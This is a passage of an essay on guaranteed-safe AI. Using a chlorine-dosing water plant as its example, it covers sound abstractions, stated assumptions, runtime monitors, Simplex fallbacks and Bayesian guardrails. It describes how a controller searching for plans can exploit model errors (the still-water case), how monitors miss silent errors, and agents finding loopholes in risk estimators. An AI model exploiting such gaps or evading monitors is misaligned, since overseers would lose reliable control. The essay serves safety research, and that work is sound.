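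How much the bound loosens when the model allows any correlation between detector failures depends on whether an accident needs one detector to fail or both. Suppose the plant's camera and pressure mat each miss 1 per cent of workers. If an accident needs only one of them to fail, its probability is at most 2 per cent, whatever the correlation. Assuming independence would lower this only to 1.99 per cent. If an accident needs both to fail, the worst case is 1 per cent, which is a hundred times the figure for independent failures and no better than the bound with one detector. To get a tighter bound, the engineers have to put evidence about shared causes of failure into the model.

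Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that their method balances security and usefulness better than earlier methods on standard tests for agents that use a command line or call software tools. So a proof that covers a whole set of distributions can be tight enough to be useful, at least where the actions are computer commands.

### What a sound abstraction relates

World models at Level 4 have to be sound abstractions of physical law, and a footnote in the GS AI paper gives the exact condition. Call the detailed state space X and the coarse one A. (This A has nothing to do with the set of actions in Definition B.1.) The detailed dynamics f gives what follows each detailed state, and the coarse dynamics g does the same for coarse states. A relation a assigns to each detailed state the coarse states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

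f∘a ⪯ a∘g,

where the composition runs from left to right. Take any detailed state, let it evolve for one step, and then describe the result in coarse terms. Whatever you get must be among the results of describing the state first and letting the coarse model evolve.

An example with three detailed states, 1, 3 and 5 mg/L, illustrates the condition. The coarse state is "fine" at 1 and 3 mg/L and "over" at 5 mg/L. One large dose raises 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and leaves 5 unchanged. The footnote uses probabilities, but the coarse model here gives a set of possible next states.

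| Detailed state | After a dose | Described afterwards (f, then a) | Described first (a) | Coarse model allows (a, then g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | fine | fine | fine or over |
| 3 | 5 | over | fine | fine or over |
| 5 | 5 | over | over | over |

Each entry in the third column falls within the corresponding entry in the fifth, so the abstraction is sound. If the modeller had written that "fine" always leads to "fine", the second row would break this condition, and a verifier using the coarse model could approve a dose that takes the water over the limit. In the first row, a dose at 1 mg/L is harmless, but the coarse model doesn't distinguish 1 from 3. To be sound, it has to include the worse outcome, so a verifier would forbid the harmless dose.

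As with the renamed states, every row would still satisfy the condition if the numbers were fluoride concentrations. A soundness proof relates A to X, and both are mathematical objects, so the problem of binding A to physical reality becomes the problem of binding X to it.

This may be progress for physical quantities, since physicists have very good evidence for what "charge" or "mass" refers to. But the safety specification uses words like "worker", and the relation a must determine which arrangements of particles count as a worker. Someone could write a version of a that assigns "worker present" to every arrangement with a badge in the enclosure. With a suitable g, the abstraction would still be sound, because the condition tests whether a fits the dynamics, not whether it matches what people mean by "worker".

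### Starting from physics

Dalrymple and colleagues call deriving models from physical law a very ambitious approach. They think the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and they would add a requirement to the specification that the system stay inside those domains. To keep the computation manageable, they suggest stacking approximate models, as scientists do when they treat fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and so on.

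For the claim about accuracy, they cite the physicist Sean Carroll. His paper *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) discusses the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. It is an effective field theory, meaning that it includes a specification of where it applies. Carroll argues that once experiments have tested such a theory within its domain, physicists can be confident that it will remain accurate there. The tested domain reaches energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve fewer than ten. It excludes places like the surroundings of black holes, but a model of a water plant doesn't need to cover those. Carroll claims only that physicists understand this one level of description in this regime, not that they understand every higher level.

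Connecting that level to pipes and people is a separate problem. Omohundro (2024), who also co-wrote the earlier paper, reported a lot of misunderstanding and scepticism about how physics relates to the engineering disciplines in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. In Omohundro's view, each discipline has a stack of models in which each layer justifies the one above. In chip design, for example, digital circuits rest on a physical layout, which rests on the physics of solid materials.

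Several people disputed this in a public discussion the same year. One was willing to bet at high odds that some everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands, and also argued that the steps between layers are local and improvised. Engineers simplify one way for optical fibre and another for friction, and they mostly fit the higher-level model to measurements instead of deriving it. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze couldn't predict the forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

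A second commenter replied that an exact simulation on an imaginary, unlimited computer would give the right freezing point, and that physicists know what they leave out at each step. The same commenter estimated that on real computers, simulations that start from quarks can handle only about two protons or neutrons. An oxygen nucleus contains sixteen.

The two commenters were partly arguing about different things. The freezing point of water may well follow from the Core Theory even if nobody can derive it, but a Level 4 world model requires the derivation. The second commenter defended the physics throughout, but probably agreed that the gap was a serious obstacle for formal verification.

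Omohundro answers that simulation isn't the only way to prove things. For example, we can prove that the energy of an ideal mass on a spring stays constant, which limits its motion for all time, without calculating its position at any given moment. This is a fair point, and the proof about decay rates was of the same kind. But such shortcuts have to exist, and somebody has to find them. Omohundro also accepts that two steps between quantum equations and ordinary matter lack a general formal justification, although the evidence for them is extremely good. The first is how definite measurement results arise, and the second is how the random motion of molecules produces the behaviour of a gas. Omohundro would add both to the formal system as axioms. This seems sensible, but it means that even the most rigorous derivation would depend on experimental results at intermediate steps.

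Omohundro's best example also shows how an accepted abstraction can fail. Programmers rely on a digital model of memory in which a bit changes only when a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells, an electrical effect that the digital model omits. The model was therefore never a sound abstraction of those chips, though it worked well for ordinary programs. Omohundro concludes that chips need formal models of the electrical layer too. They probably do, but engineers would first have to know which electrical effects to include.

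The laws of physics also don't include the facts about a particular place. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in their footnote about toxic molecules, and propose to infer the initial and boundary conditions from data, with conservative allowances for error. Ammann adds, correctly, that a model with nondeterminism doesn't need complete data about the starting state. The proof about decay rates, for example, needed only a level of 3 or less at the start. But the range of starting states has to contain the real one. If it includes only states with an empty enclosure and a worker is inside, the model is wrong about the enclosure, however accurate its physical laws are.

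### Evidence that the real system stays inside

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a computer scientist who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that adding a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that time analysing threats directly. Jobst Heitzig made a similar point in reply to Omohundro's request, writing that since all models are wrong to some extent, it is unclear what the guarantee guarantees.

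Over-approximation partly answers the objection that "all models are wrong." That is a good objection to a model that puts d at exactly 0.8, but a model that only places d between 0.8 and 0.95 can be true. Heitzig already leaned towards this kind of reasoning and found worst-case methods more natural for guarantees than purely probabilistic ones.

No verifier can prove that d stays in the range, because that is still a claim about pipes and weather. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that researchers can check that a model contains the measurements they have, but can't prove that it contains everything the real system might do. Newer methods make the fitting more general and more rigorous. The method in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* works for any model whose equations can be differentiated twice, while many earlier methods handled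 only linear models. But the guarantee still depends on measurements of the system taken under only some conditions.

Suppose the engineers measure d during 1,000 hours, chosen at random from conditions like those the plant will face, and it is never above 0.95. They can then be 95 per cent confident that d exceeds 0.95 in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of hours, which could still be 26 hours a year. If one of those hours can push the level only slightly above 3, the level will stay below 4. But hours of unusual weather tend to come together, and a week of continuous cold could push the level past 4.

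An explanation of why d can't exceed 0.95 would therefore be more useful than another thousand readings. Chemistry can provide one, since decay depends on temperature and the water company knows how cold its water gets. The appeal to physics is most convincing here, and it can give good reasons for a bound without deriving the whole plant from quarks.

A harder problem is that a range covers only the things the modeller thought to vary. Widening the range of d wouldn't account for a booster station that adds chlorine two kilometres from the plant, because the equation has no term for chlorine added outside the plant. The engineers could add a term, w, for unknown sources, but they would have to guess how large w can be because they would have nothing to measure.

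Over-approximation can sometimes repair a doubtful binding. If the analyser is on the outlet pipe, the model can let the level at the tap differ from the reading by up to a stated allowance. The proof then applies to the level at the tap. Whether the allowance is large enough is a question of fidelity, which sampling at taps can answer. But someone has to notice that the analyser doesn't measure the level at the tap before they can add the allowance.

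### When nothing is permitted

It is easy to build a sound model, because a model in which anything can follow anything contains all real behaviour. But such a model is useless, because no controller would pass verification in it. Hatfield-Dodds has rejected the idea that anyone can build over-approximations of the real world that are both sound and useful. This is a much stronger objection than the complaint that the problem has only been moved elsewhere.

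This can happen quickly at the plant. If d stays between 0.8 and 0.95 and unknown sources can add anything from 0 to 0.15 mg/L an hour, the highest level that can follow from 3 is 0.95 × 3 + 0.15 + u, or 3 + u. The only steady dose that keeps this maximum at 3 is therefore zero. Because of a small allowance for unknown sources, the plant could add no disinfectant, and the town's drinking water might contain none.

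Measurement can win the dose back. Suppose a probe at the tap gives a reading r each hour that is never wrong by more than 0.2, and the controller adds

2.85 − 0.95 × (r + 0.2) mg/L,

or nothing if that number is negative. When the tap is low, the controller can afford a large dose, because even the worst case leaves the level at 3 or less. With the same ranges for d and w, every hourly level after the first lies between 2 and 3. The model is as loose as before, but now the controller has to survive only one hour of ignorance at a time.

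Whether a loose model is useless therefore depends a lot on what the system can observe. But the new proof relies on a working probe at the tap. If the model also allowed for a stuck probe, it would again rule out any dosing.

Useful proofs exist where engineers can justify assumptions of this kind. Researchers formally verified part of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that has since gone into service. They assumed, among other things, that the aircraft respond correctly to its advice. Ammann thinks GS AI suits well-understood domains that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with sets of possible behaviours, but the range of possible human behaviour is very wide. Ammann'sview of where GS AI applies accepts part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection.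 No one has yet built enough of these models to know how many valuable systems fall within the limits Ammann describes.

### Three replacements for "harmful"

The sharpest exchange on these questions was about machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues give screening genetic sequences as an example of GS AI. A system would use a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Hatfield-Dodds objected to an earlier version of the idea, by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, saying that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

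Andrew Dickson, another critic, argued that the proof would require simulating a new virus and a complete human body over a period of years to predict precisely how the virus affects a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated.

Dickson's version replaces "harmful" with something like "damages the simulated body", which is close to what people mean by the word. Its main problem is fidelity, since nobody can build the simulation. Binding would also cause some trouble, because a simulated body would have a temperature and a heartbeat, but someone would still have to specify which changes count as harm, and in whose body.

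Ammann replied that a sound model would be enough, even if it is imprecise. For example, guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, which requires modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. Ammann accepts that such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current methods.

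The predicate "can enter a human cell" is an attractive over-approximation of infection because it covers every virus that infects people, along with some harmless things, and requires modeling only a patch of membrane rather than a whole body. But the paper's own specification also mentions toxic chemicals, which can hurt people without infecting them, so the largest remaining gap is in specification adequacy. The model of cell entry would also have to be sound for the cells of everyone it is supposed to protect.

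Omohundro denied having proposed any automatic judgement about which sequences are safe. He said a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would make only those. The proof would show only that nobody, including a powerful AI system, can get the machine to make a sequence that isn't on the list.

"On the approved list" is by far the easiest of the three predicates to verify, because it only requires comparing one string of letters with others. It is also tied fairly well to the physical world. Engineers have to ensure that the machine makes the sequence it has checked and that nobody can tamper with it, which are hard but familiar problems. The list would be immediately useful against pathogens that experts already recognise, because the board can leave them off without a theory of harm.

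For a new sequence, though, the board has to use ordinary scientific evidence to answer the question that Dickson and Ammann were arguing about. If the board approves something dangerous, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid. Omohundro's proposal is the most practical of the three because it gives up the kind of specification that GS AI was meant to provide. It sets a rule about outputs, like a cap on how much chlorine solution the controller may pump, and the proof does not cover the claim that following the rule prevents harm.

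## Stating the assumptions and checking them in operation

No verifier can prove that every sequence on an approved list is harmless, or that between 80 and 95 per cent of the chlorine at the tap survives each hour. Both are assumptions about the world. Engineers can write such assumptions down and test some of them while the system is running.

### What the assumptions have to connect

Li and colleagues give a rule for carrying a proof over to a real system. It involves four things: the real system w, the conditions e that it meets in operation, the model m, and the material x that engineers used to build or tune the model, such as calibration logs and training images. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x. An operational guarantee G is a property of w and e. An assumption A is a claim about all four together. The rule is:

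If Ĝ holds of (m, x), and A holds of (w, e, m, x), then G holds of (w, e).

At the water plant, Ĝ might be the claim that chlorine in the model never exceeds 3 mg/L, and G the claim that chlorine in the water from people's kitchen taps never does. A must then include every assumption that connects the two: the probe's error is still within the 0.2 mg/L in the calibration log, the survival rate stays in its range, and nobody else adds chlorine. A must also include the claim that the variable "tap_chlorine" stands for what its designation describes. A binding can therefore be one of the assumptions in this rule, if somebody thinks to write it down.

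The rule is nearly true by definition, because if Ĝ holds and G fails, then A must have been false or incomplete. It is useful because engineers who apply it have to list their assumptions, which other people can then dispute and test. Li and colleagues accept only assumptions that could turn out false, which excludes statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". One of their examples is the assumption of no distribution shift, which means that data in operation follows the same pattern as the data in x. Statistical tests can show that this assumption has failed.

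Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance to find out which assumptions researchers state. They looked for phrases such as "subject to" and "provided that", and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They tried to write each assumption in symbols, then sorted the assumptions under 14 tags developed from the papers. One assumption could carry several tags, so the percentages they report are shares of 637 tags.

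Over half of the tags concern modelling. The largest share, 35.5 per cent, is for the mathematical form of the model. Model validity, the assumption that the model is accurate over a stated range of conditions, makes up 14.3 per cent. Sensing and perception together make up only 8.5 per cent, although a missed obstacle or a late reading can invalidate a safety guarantee. Many of the papers seem to assume accurate sensors without saying so.

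Li and colleagues describe one exception, a safety proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. The plant could adopt a similar condition, such as "at most two of any 24 hourly readings are missing", and a simple program could check it. Li and colleagues want authors to give similar figures for noise, delay and missed detections, and to show how the guarantee weakens as these figures get worse. They also found that authors usually describe uncertainty with fixed bounds rather than probabilities, which makes it hard to tell how much risk remains.

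None of the 14 tags covers assumptions about what a term stands for. Such assumptions may have been tagged as sensing or model validity, but it is more likely that authors hardly ever stated them. Other gaps may be smaller than they look, because sorting by hand involves judgement, the broad tag for the model's form may include some assumptions about sensors, and authors with limited space leave out what their readers already accept. The survey also excluded research on how people interact with machines, so it is a poor guide to how engineers state assumptions about people.

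### Wrong with a probability of at most ε

An assumption may also hold only most of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues offer their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ as a very simple example of how to allow for this. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right then, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on. Multiplying these n factors gives a lower bound on the probability that the model is right at every step, in which case the proved property holds. The property may also hold when the model is wrong, but the proof does not show that it will.

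Suppose each step lasts a minute and the property covers 10,000 steps, or about a week. If ε is 0.0001, the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If ε is 0.000001, the bound is about 0.99. When ε is small, (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵋ, so the bound depends almost entirely on the product nε. To keep the bound at 0.99 or higher, the engineers need an ε of no more than about 0.01/n.

The multiplication is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors, so an average error rate isn't enough. Suppose a valve opens for a test during exactly one minute in every 10,000, and the model leaves the test out. The model is then wrong in only 0.01 per cent of minutes, but its chance of getting through 10,000 minutes without an error is 0, rather than the 0.37 that multiplication gives. Engineers who know only the average rate need the weaker bound 1 − nε, which gives 0 for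 the first value of ε and 0.99 for the second.

The formula fits binding errors badly, because a variable that describes the wrong pipe does so at every step. If the engineers think there is a 2 per cent chance of such an error, they should multiply the bound by 0.98 once, whether the guarantee covers a minute or a year. Shortening that period doesn't reduce the doubt, so they have to send someone to look at the pipe.

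ε itself has to come from somewhere. As with the detectors, n steps without an error support only a bound of about 3/n. For an ε of one in a million, the engineers would need three million minutes without an error, which is nearly six years, and conditions would have to stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

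A controller that searches for good plans can make the estimate of ε wrong even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the model overstates how fast chlorine disappears when the water in the pipes is almost still. Under the old controller, the water was almost still for one minute in 10,000, so the engineers measured an ε of 0.0001. The new controller is rewarded for saving electricity. Keeping the water still uses little electricity and is safe according to the model, so the controller does it for hours every night, and the model is now wrong for a third of the day.

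This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss for proxies in specifications, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. If one candidate plan in 10,000 looks good only because of an error in the model, a search through a million candidates will find about a hundred such plans. If they also score better than every plan the model evaluates correctly, the search will almost always select one of them. The error rate among selected plans can therefore be close to 1 even though the rate among all plans is 0.0001.

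The engineers can restrict the controller to the conditions in which they measured the model's errors, for instance by adding a minimum flow to the specification. This would solve the problem of still water. But they would have to know which conditions matter, and the controller would still search for errors within the permitted range.

### Watching the model in operation

A *runtime monitor* compares observations with the model's predictions during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one for GS AI, together with a trustworthy backup system, because simply turning off a controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

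The plant's model can serve as an example, with the same range of survival rates, a steady dose of 0.15 mg/L an hour, and an hourly tap reading that is wrong by at most 0.2.

1. The monitor predicts. A reading of 2.0 means that the true level is between 1.8 and 2.2. An hour later the level must be between 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.15 = 1.59 and 0.95 × 2.2 + 0.15 = 2.24, so the next reading must be between 1.39 and 2.44.
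2. The monitor compares. A reading of 2.3 agrees with the model. A reading of 2.7 contradicts it.
3. After a contradiction, the monitor raises an alarm. At least one assumption is false, but the reading doesn't show whether the cause is the decay rate, the probe or an unknown source of chlorine.
4. A simpler controller takes over, and a technician investigates.

The second step is harder for a model that gives probabilities, because it rules no reading out as impossible. Engineers must therefore choose how improbable a reading has to be to trigger an alarm. If one ordinary reading in a hundred meets that threshold, hourly readings will cause about 88 false alarms a year, and the staff may stop paying attention.

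How far back a monitor's comparisons go also affects whether it detects a broken assumption. Suppose that each hour an unknown source adds 0.1 mg/L and 95 per cent of the chlorine survives, and that the probe is exact. The level starts at 2 mg/L, climbs towards 5 and passes the legal limit of 4 after 22 hours. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one never raises an alarm, because each hourly rise is small enough to fit the model. If the monitor instead calculates what the model allows from the first reading onwards, it raises an alarm after four hours, when the reading is about 2.56 and the maximum allowed is about 2.55.

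Robotics researchers already build monitors of this general kind. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, which tests a robot's planned actions against a separately trained world model whose parameters stay fixed during the check. Another survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), includes an experiment in which a monitor compared expected with observed behaviour on a real quadcopter. The survey treats this as evidence about anomaly detection, which is only part of a monitor's purpose.

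### Handing over control

The usual design for the handover is the *Simplex architecture*. Zheng and colleagues describe it as a capable but unverified controller, a monitor, and a verified safe controller that gives up performance to be easier to analyse. In a car, the safe controller might only brake. When the monitor detects that the conditions for trusting the capable controller no longer hold, control passes to the safe one. Shielding is a gentler option that blocks or changes individual commands and leaves the capable controller in charge.

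The safe controller also needs assumptions, and they should be weaker than the ones that have just failed. A fixed dose of 0.15 is safe in the plant's model only if nobody else adds chlorine. If chlorine from an unknown source set off the alarm, the proof for the fixed dose also fails. Stopping the dose requires fewer assumptions, but the town can't go without disinfection for long, so the fallback might have to be a person with a test kit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through machines, warns that one fault in the sensors, the model or the timing can defeat both the safeguard and the fallback.

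The switch also has to come early enough. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, a handover fails if the backup takes over in a state or at a time from which nobody has shown it can recover. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AESOP, a system that accounts for the delay in choosing a fallback. A fast onboard program detects anomalies, and a slower AI model then chooses the fallback. While the slower model runs, the controller makes only movements that keep the fallback possible. AESOP reached safety in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that ignored that delay.

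*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that systems built on large general-purpose AI models usually lack both a verified fallback and a certified region outside which the fallback must take over. They increasingly have layers of safety checks, so they seem better at detecting problems than at recovering from them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. This makes verification easier because the proof covers fewer steps, but a time limit alone does not make the system safer over a long period. With an ε of 0.0001 per step, the bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.99 for 100 steps, but it falls to 0.37 over a hundred such periods in a row.

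Renewing a certificate helps when it includes a new check of the physical system, because rerunning the verifier on the old model would add nothing. The proof that relies on the drifting probe holds for five weeks, so the certificate could expire then unless a technician recalibrates the probe. The technician could also test the water at a few kitchen taps during the same visit.

### Silent errors and late alarms

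A monitor can't detect an error that leaves the observations unchanged, as with the stuck probe or the analyser on the outlet pipe. Monitoring is therefore much more useful for checking fidelity than for checking binding. It reveals a bad binding only if the wrong quantity and the right one lead to different readings somewhere.

Zheng and colleagues point out that some verified properties can't be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future. They give the example of a car's scene description that omits a pedestrian. Reasoning from that description can be formally correct and still lead the car into the pedestrian. A monitor that reads the same description won't detect the error unless data from another sensor contradicts the description.

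In other cases the alarm comes after the harm. If a faulty booster station releases 3 mg/L just after an hourly reading, people can drink the water for most of an hour before the monitor detects the fault. More frequent readings would shorten the delay. They would help less in the pump enclosure, where an injury may be the first evidence against the assumption that nobody is inside. A monitor is most useful for harms that build up slowly through measured quantities, as harm from chlorine in a pipe usually does.

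The transfer rule suggests that runtime monitoring is useful even when the proof is certain, although one critic of GS AI, who called monitoring an excellent idea, said it would be pointless for anyone who believed the guarantee. The rule has two premises, and a proof establishes only the first, that Ĝ holds of the model. An engineer can therefore be certain of the proof but only 95 per cent sure of the assumptions. If a monitor catches four out of five violations of them in time, the chance of an unprotected failure falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

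Engineers can also include the monitor in the system they verify. The proof for the plant then no longer needs the assumption that nobody else adds chlorine. It needs only the weaker assumption that if somebody does, the readings will show it early enough for the fallback to work. This holds for the slow leak, so the guarantee now covers a case in which the original assumption fails.

This answers the objection as long as people state the guarantee with its conditions, though the critic is right about anyone who advertises it without them. If the model is a sound over-approximation, it allows everything the plant can do, and a working monitor will never raise an alarm. A genuine alarm therefore proves that the model was not sound.

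### The most pessimistic plausible theory

A monitor checks one model against the world. Another approach is to keep many models and be as cautious as the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what this can guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each candidate model, which they call a theory, has a prior probability that data updates to a posterior probability. Each theory also predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and a guardrail rejects the action if the predicted risk is too high.

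One illustration is a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outweigh the correct member. If it follows whoever predicts the most harm, its estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's. But the committee may include some very implausible theories, so the method has to exclude those without excluding the correct one.

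To do this, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and choose a small number α. A theory stays in the credible set if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all theories ranked at or above it, including itself. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

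true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any theory in the credible set.

The proof works because data from the true theory is seldom very misleading. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Unless that happens, its posterior stays above α and the theory stays in the set. The data doesn't have to come from fixed conditions, which is an advantage over estimating ε from past errors.

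The two models of the chlorine probe show how the method treats observational equivalence. The engineers gave the working-probe model a probability of 0.9 and the stuck-probe model 0.1, and no reading can change these probabilities. Averaging the models' predictions with these weights gives a 10 per cent chance that a dose will take the water over the limit. With a δ of 0.05, the bound requires an α below 0.005, so both models stay in the set. The stuck-probe model predicts certain harm, so the guardrail rejects the dose. The bound therefore holds whichever model is true, but the town again gets no disinfection until somebody tests the water.

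Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the term "harm". In one theory, H = 1 means that harm has occurred, and in another it means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so data cannot favour the right one. If the records ever fail, the data will favour the wrong one. With a small enough α, though, both theories very probably stay in the credible set until the first failure. If the right theory also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt. This unusually direct treatment of binding keeps both readings of a term and acts on the more cautious one, but someone has to include the right reading among the theories.

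One experiment tested the guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards. If a reward passed a threshold, an explosion ended the run. The agent considered 1,024 theories, and the true one was always among them. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001, at the cautious end of its range.

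Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent. If each action carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 actions is 93 per cent. The risk threshold for single actions must therefore be very low if the system will act many times.

The main condition is that the true theory is among those considered, with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the paper, argues that this nearly restates the original problem, because knowing that the condition holds would require showing that the system can represent the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. It adds that the guarantee disappears completely if the condition fails.

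Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data comes from fixed conditions, the posterior settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict the readings very well and still be wrong about harm, as the stuck probe shows. Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but the guardrail then has to take account of harms predicted by some very unlikely theories. For example, if a million theories have equal prior probability, a δ of 0.05 requires an α below 0.00000005.

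The paper leaves other problems open, including how to compute these probabilities for realistic theories, how to correct for errors in the computation, and how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The last of these is another form of the still-water problem.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the guardrail into a larger design built around a Predictor, which learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed that the water is safe" from "the water is safe", and only direct measurements, computations and proofs would count as established facts. If the Predictor estimates that an action raises the risk of harm too much, the system gives no answer, which can trigger a fallback. They prove that,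 under certain assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a Predictor that causes harm by underestimating the risk in a coordinated way.

This result addresses a danger the earlier bound left open, that the risk estimator itself might be untrustworthy, but it doesn't establish that the estimates match the world. The proof defines safety relative to the posterior, meaning what one could reasonably conclude from the available data, and doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the program that would sort claims from facts, but they haven't built it. They accept that the wording of a statement doesn't fix its meaning, which has to come from the wider pattern of evidence. At the water plant, an honest Predictor with only the probe's readings would still give a probability of 0.1 that the probe is stuck.

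## Social terms: harm, consent and authority

Engineers can check whether the chlorine probe is stuck by putting it in a solution of known strength. They have no such test for whether an operator authorised a dose, a resident consented to it, or anyone was harmed. These terms are all harder to tie to physical reality than "pressure", but for different reasons. A company can define what counts as authorising a dose, so making a record can be part of the authorisation itself. A signature is evidence of consent, but consent also requires that the person was informed, which signing doesn't ensure. Harm doesn't depend on any record, and judging it requires comparing how well off people are with how well off they could reasonably expect to be.

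### Authorisation as an institutional fact

The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), distinguishes brute facts from institutional facts. The snow near Mount Everest's summit is a brute fact because it would be there even if there were no people. It is an institutional fact that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, since this depends on people accepting certain rules. Searle writes such rules in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, notes issued by the official printing bureau (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C).

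The water plant might have a rule that the dose on the screen is authorised when the operator on duty clicks the confirmation box from their own account. Under that rule, the click makes the dose authorised, whereas a reading of 3 mg/L doesn't make the chlorine concentration 3 mg/L. The water company also decides what counts as authorisation, so it can choose an action that software detects easily. In this respect, "authorised" may be easier to tie to physical reality than "chlorine at the tap".

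The log of clicks is still not the same thing as the authorisation, because either can exist without the other. Similarly, Searle points out that a banknote that fell through a crack in the floor of the printing works would be money even if nobody ever used it, because people accept the rule for the whole type rather than considering each note. For the same reason, a forged note isn't money, however many shops take it.

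| What happened | What the log shows | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague clicks at the operator's unlocked terminal | A valid click | No |
| The operator clicks, but the server crashes before saving | Nothing | Yes |
| The company suspended the operator this morning but left the account open | A valid click | No |
| The screen shows a dose of 2 mg/L, but a software error sends 20 to the controller | A valid click for 20 mg/L | Only for 2 mg/L |
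| Someone threatens the operator, who then clicks | A valid click | Depends on the rules and the law |

The first four cases depend on ordinary facts about fingers, accounts and software. Engineers can make them rarer, for instance with a fingerprint reader and a second screen that shows the dose the controller received. Coercion is harder to address because everything in X took place. The company could add the word "freely" to its rule, but then software could no longer detect X, since a threat made over the telephone leaves no trace in the log.

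Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that are provably impossible to log in to without the correct credentials among the easier applications of GS AI. This is a sensible target because "has the correct credentials" can be defined in terms of bits. The proof doesn't cover who holds the credentials, or whether that person is acting freely.

Rules like the plant's also have unclear cases, such as a deputy who covers for the operator at lunch. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this problem interpretive ambiguity and warns that it can make AI systems apply law-like principles inconsistently. The company can settle the deputy's case by amending the rule. But institutional facts can also change while every sensor and account at the plant works as before. If a court ruled that the company had no right to give cleaning doses, the operator's clicks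 would no longer authorise anything, and the world model would need a new rule.

### The same signature for different reasons

Suppose the company wants to try a stronger dose in one street and asks the residents to consent. Consent requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and choose it freely, so a resident who signs without understanding the form hasn't meaningfully consented, whichever form the company decides to accept. Understanding and free choice depend partly on what goes on in someone's mind, so "consented" depends on a latent variable.

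*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with inferring values from choices. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Similarly, anyone who sees only the signed form cannot tell whether a resident signed willingly or because the landlord insisted.

As with the stuck probe, a new observation can help, such as a private conversation between a resident and an independent visitor. But unlike a water sample, the resident may guess why the visitor is asking and give the answer that seems safest.

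Some economists try to repair preference data by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues object that someone must first judge which conditions to exclude, and the preferences themselves don't settle that. This objection seems right, and it applies to consent too. A rule that counts only free and informed signatures needs a binding for "free" and "informed", which are no easier to bind than "consented".

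### Harm compared with a default

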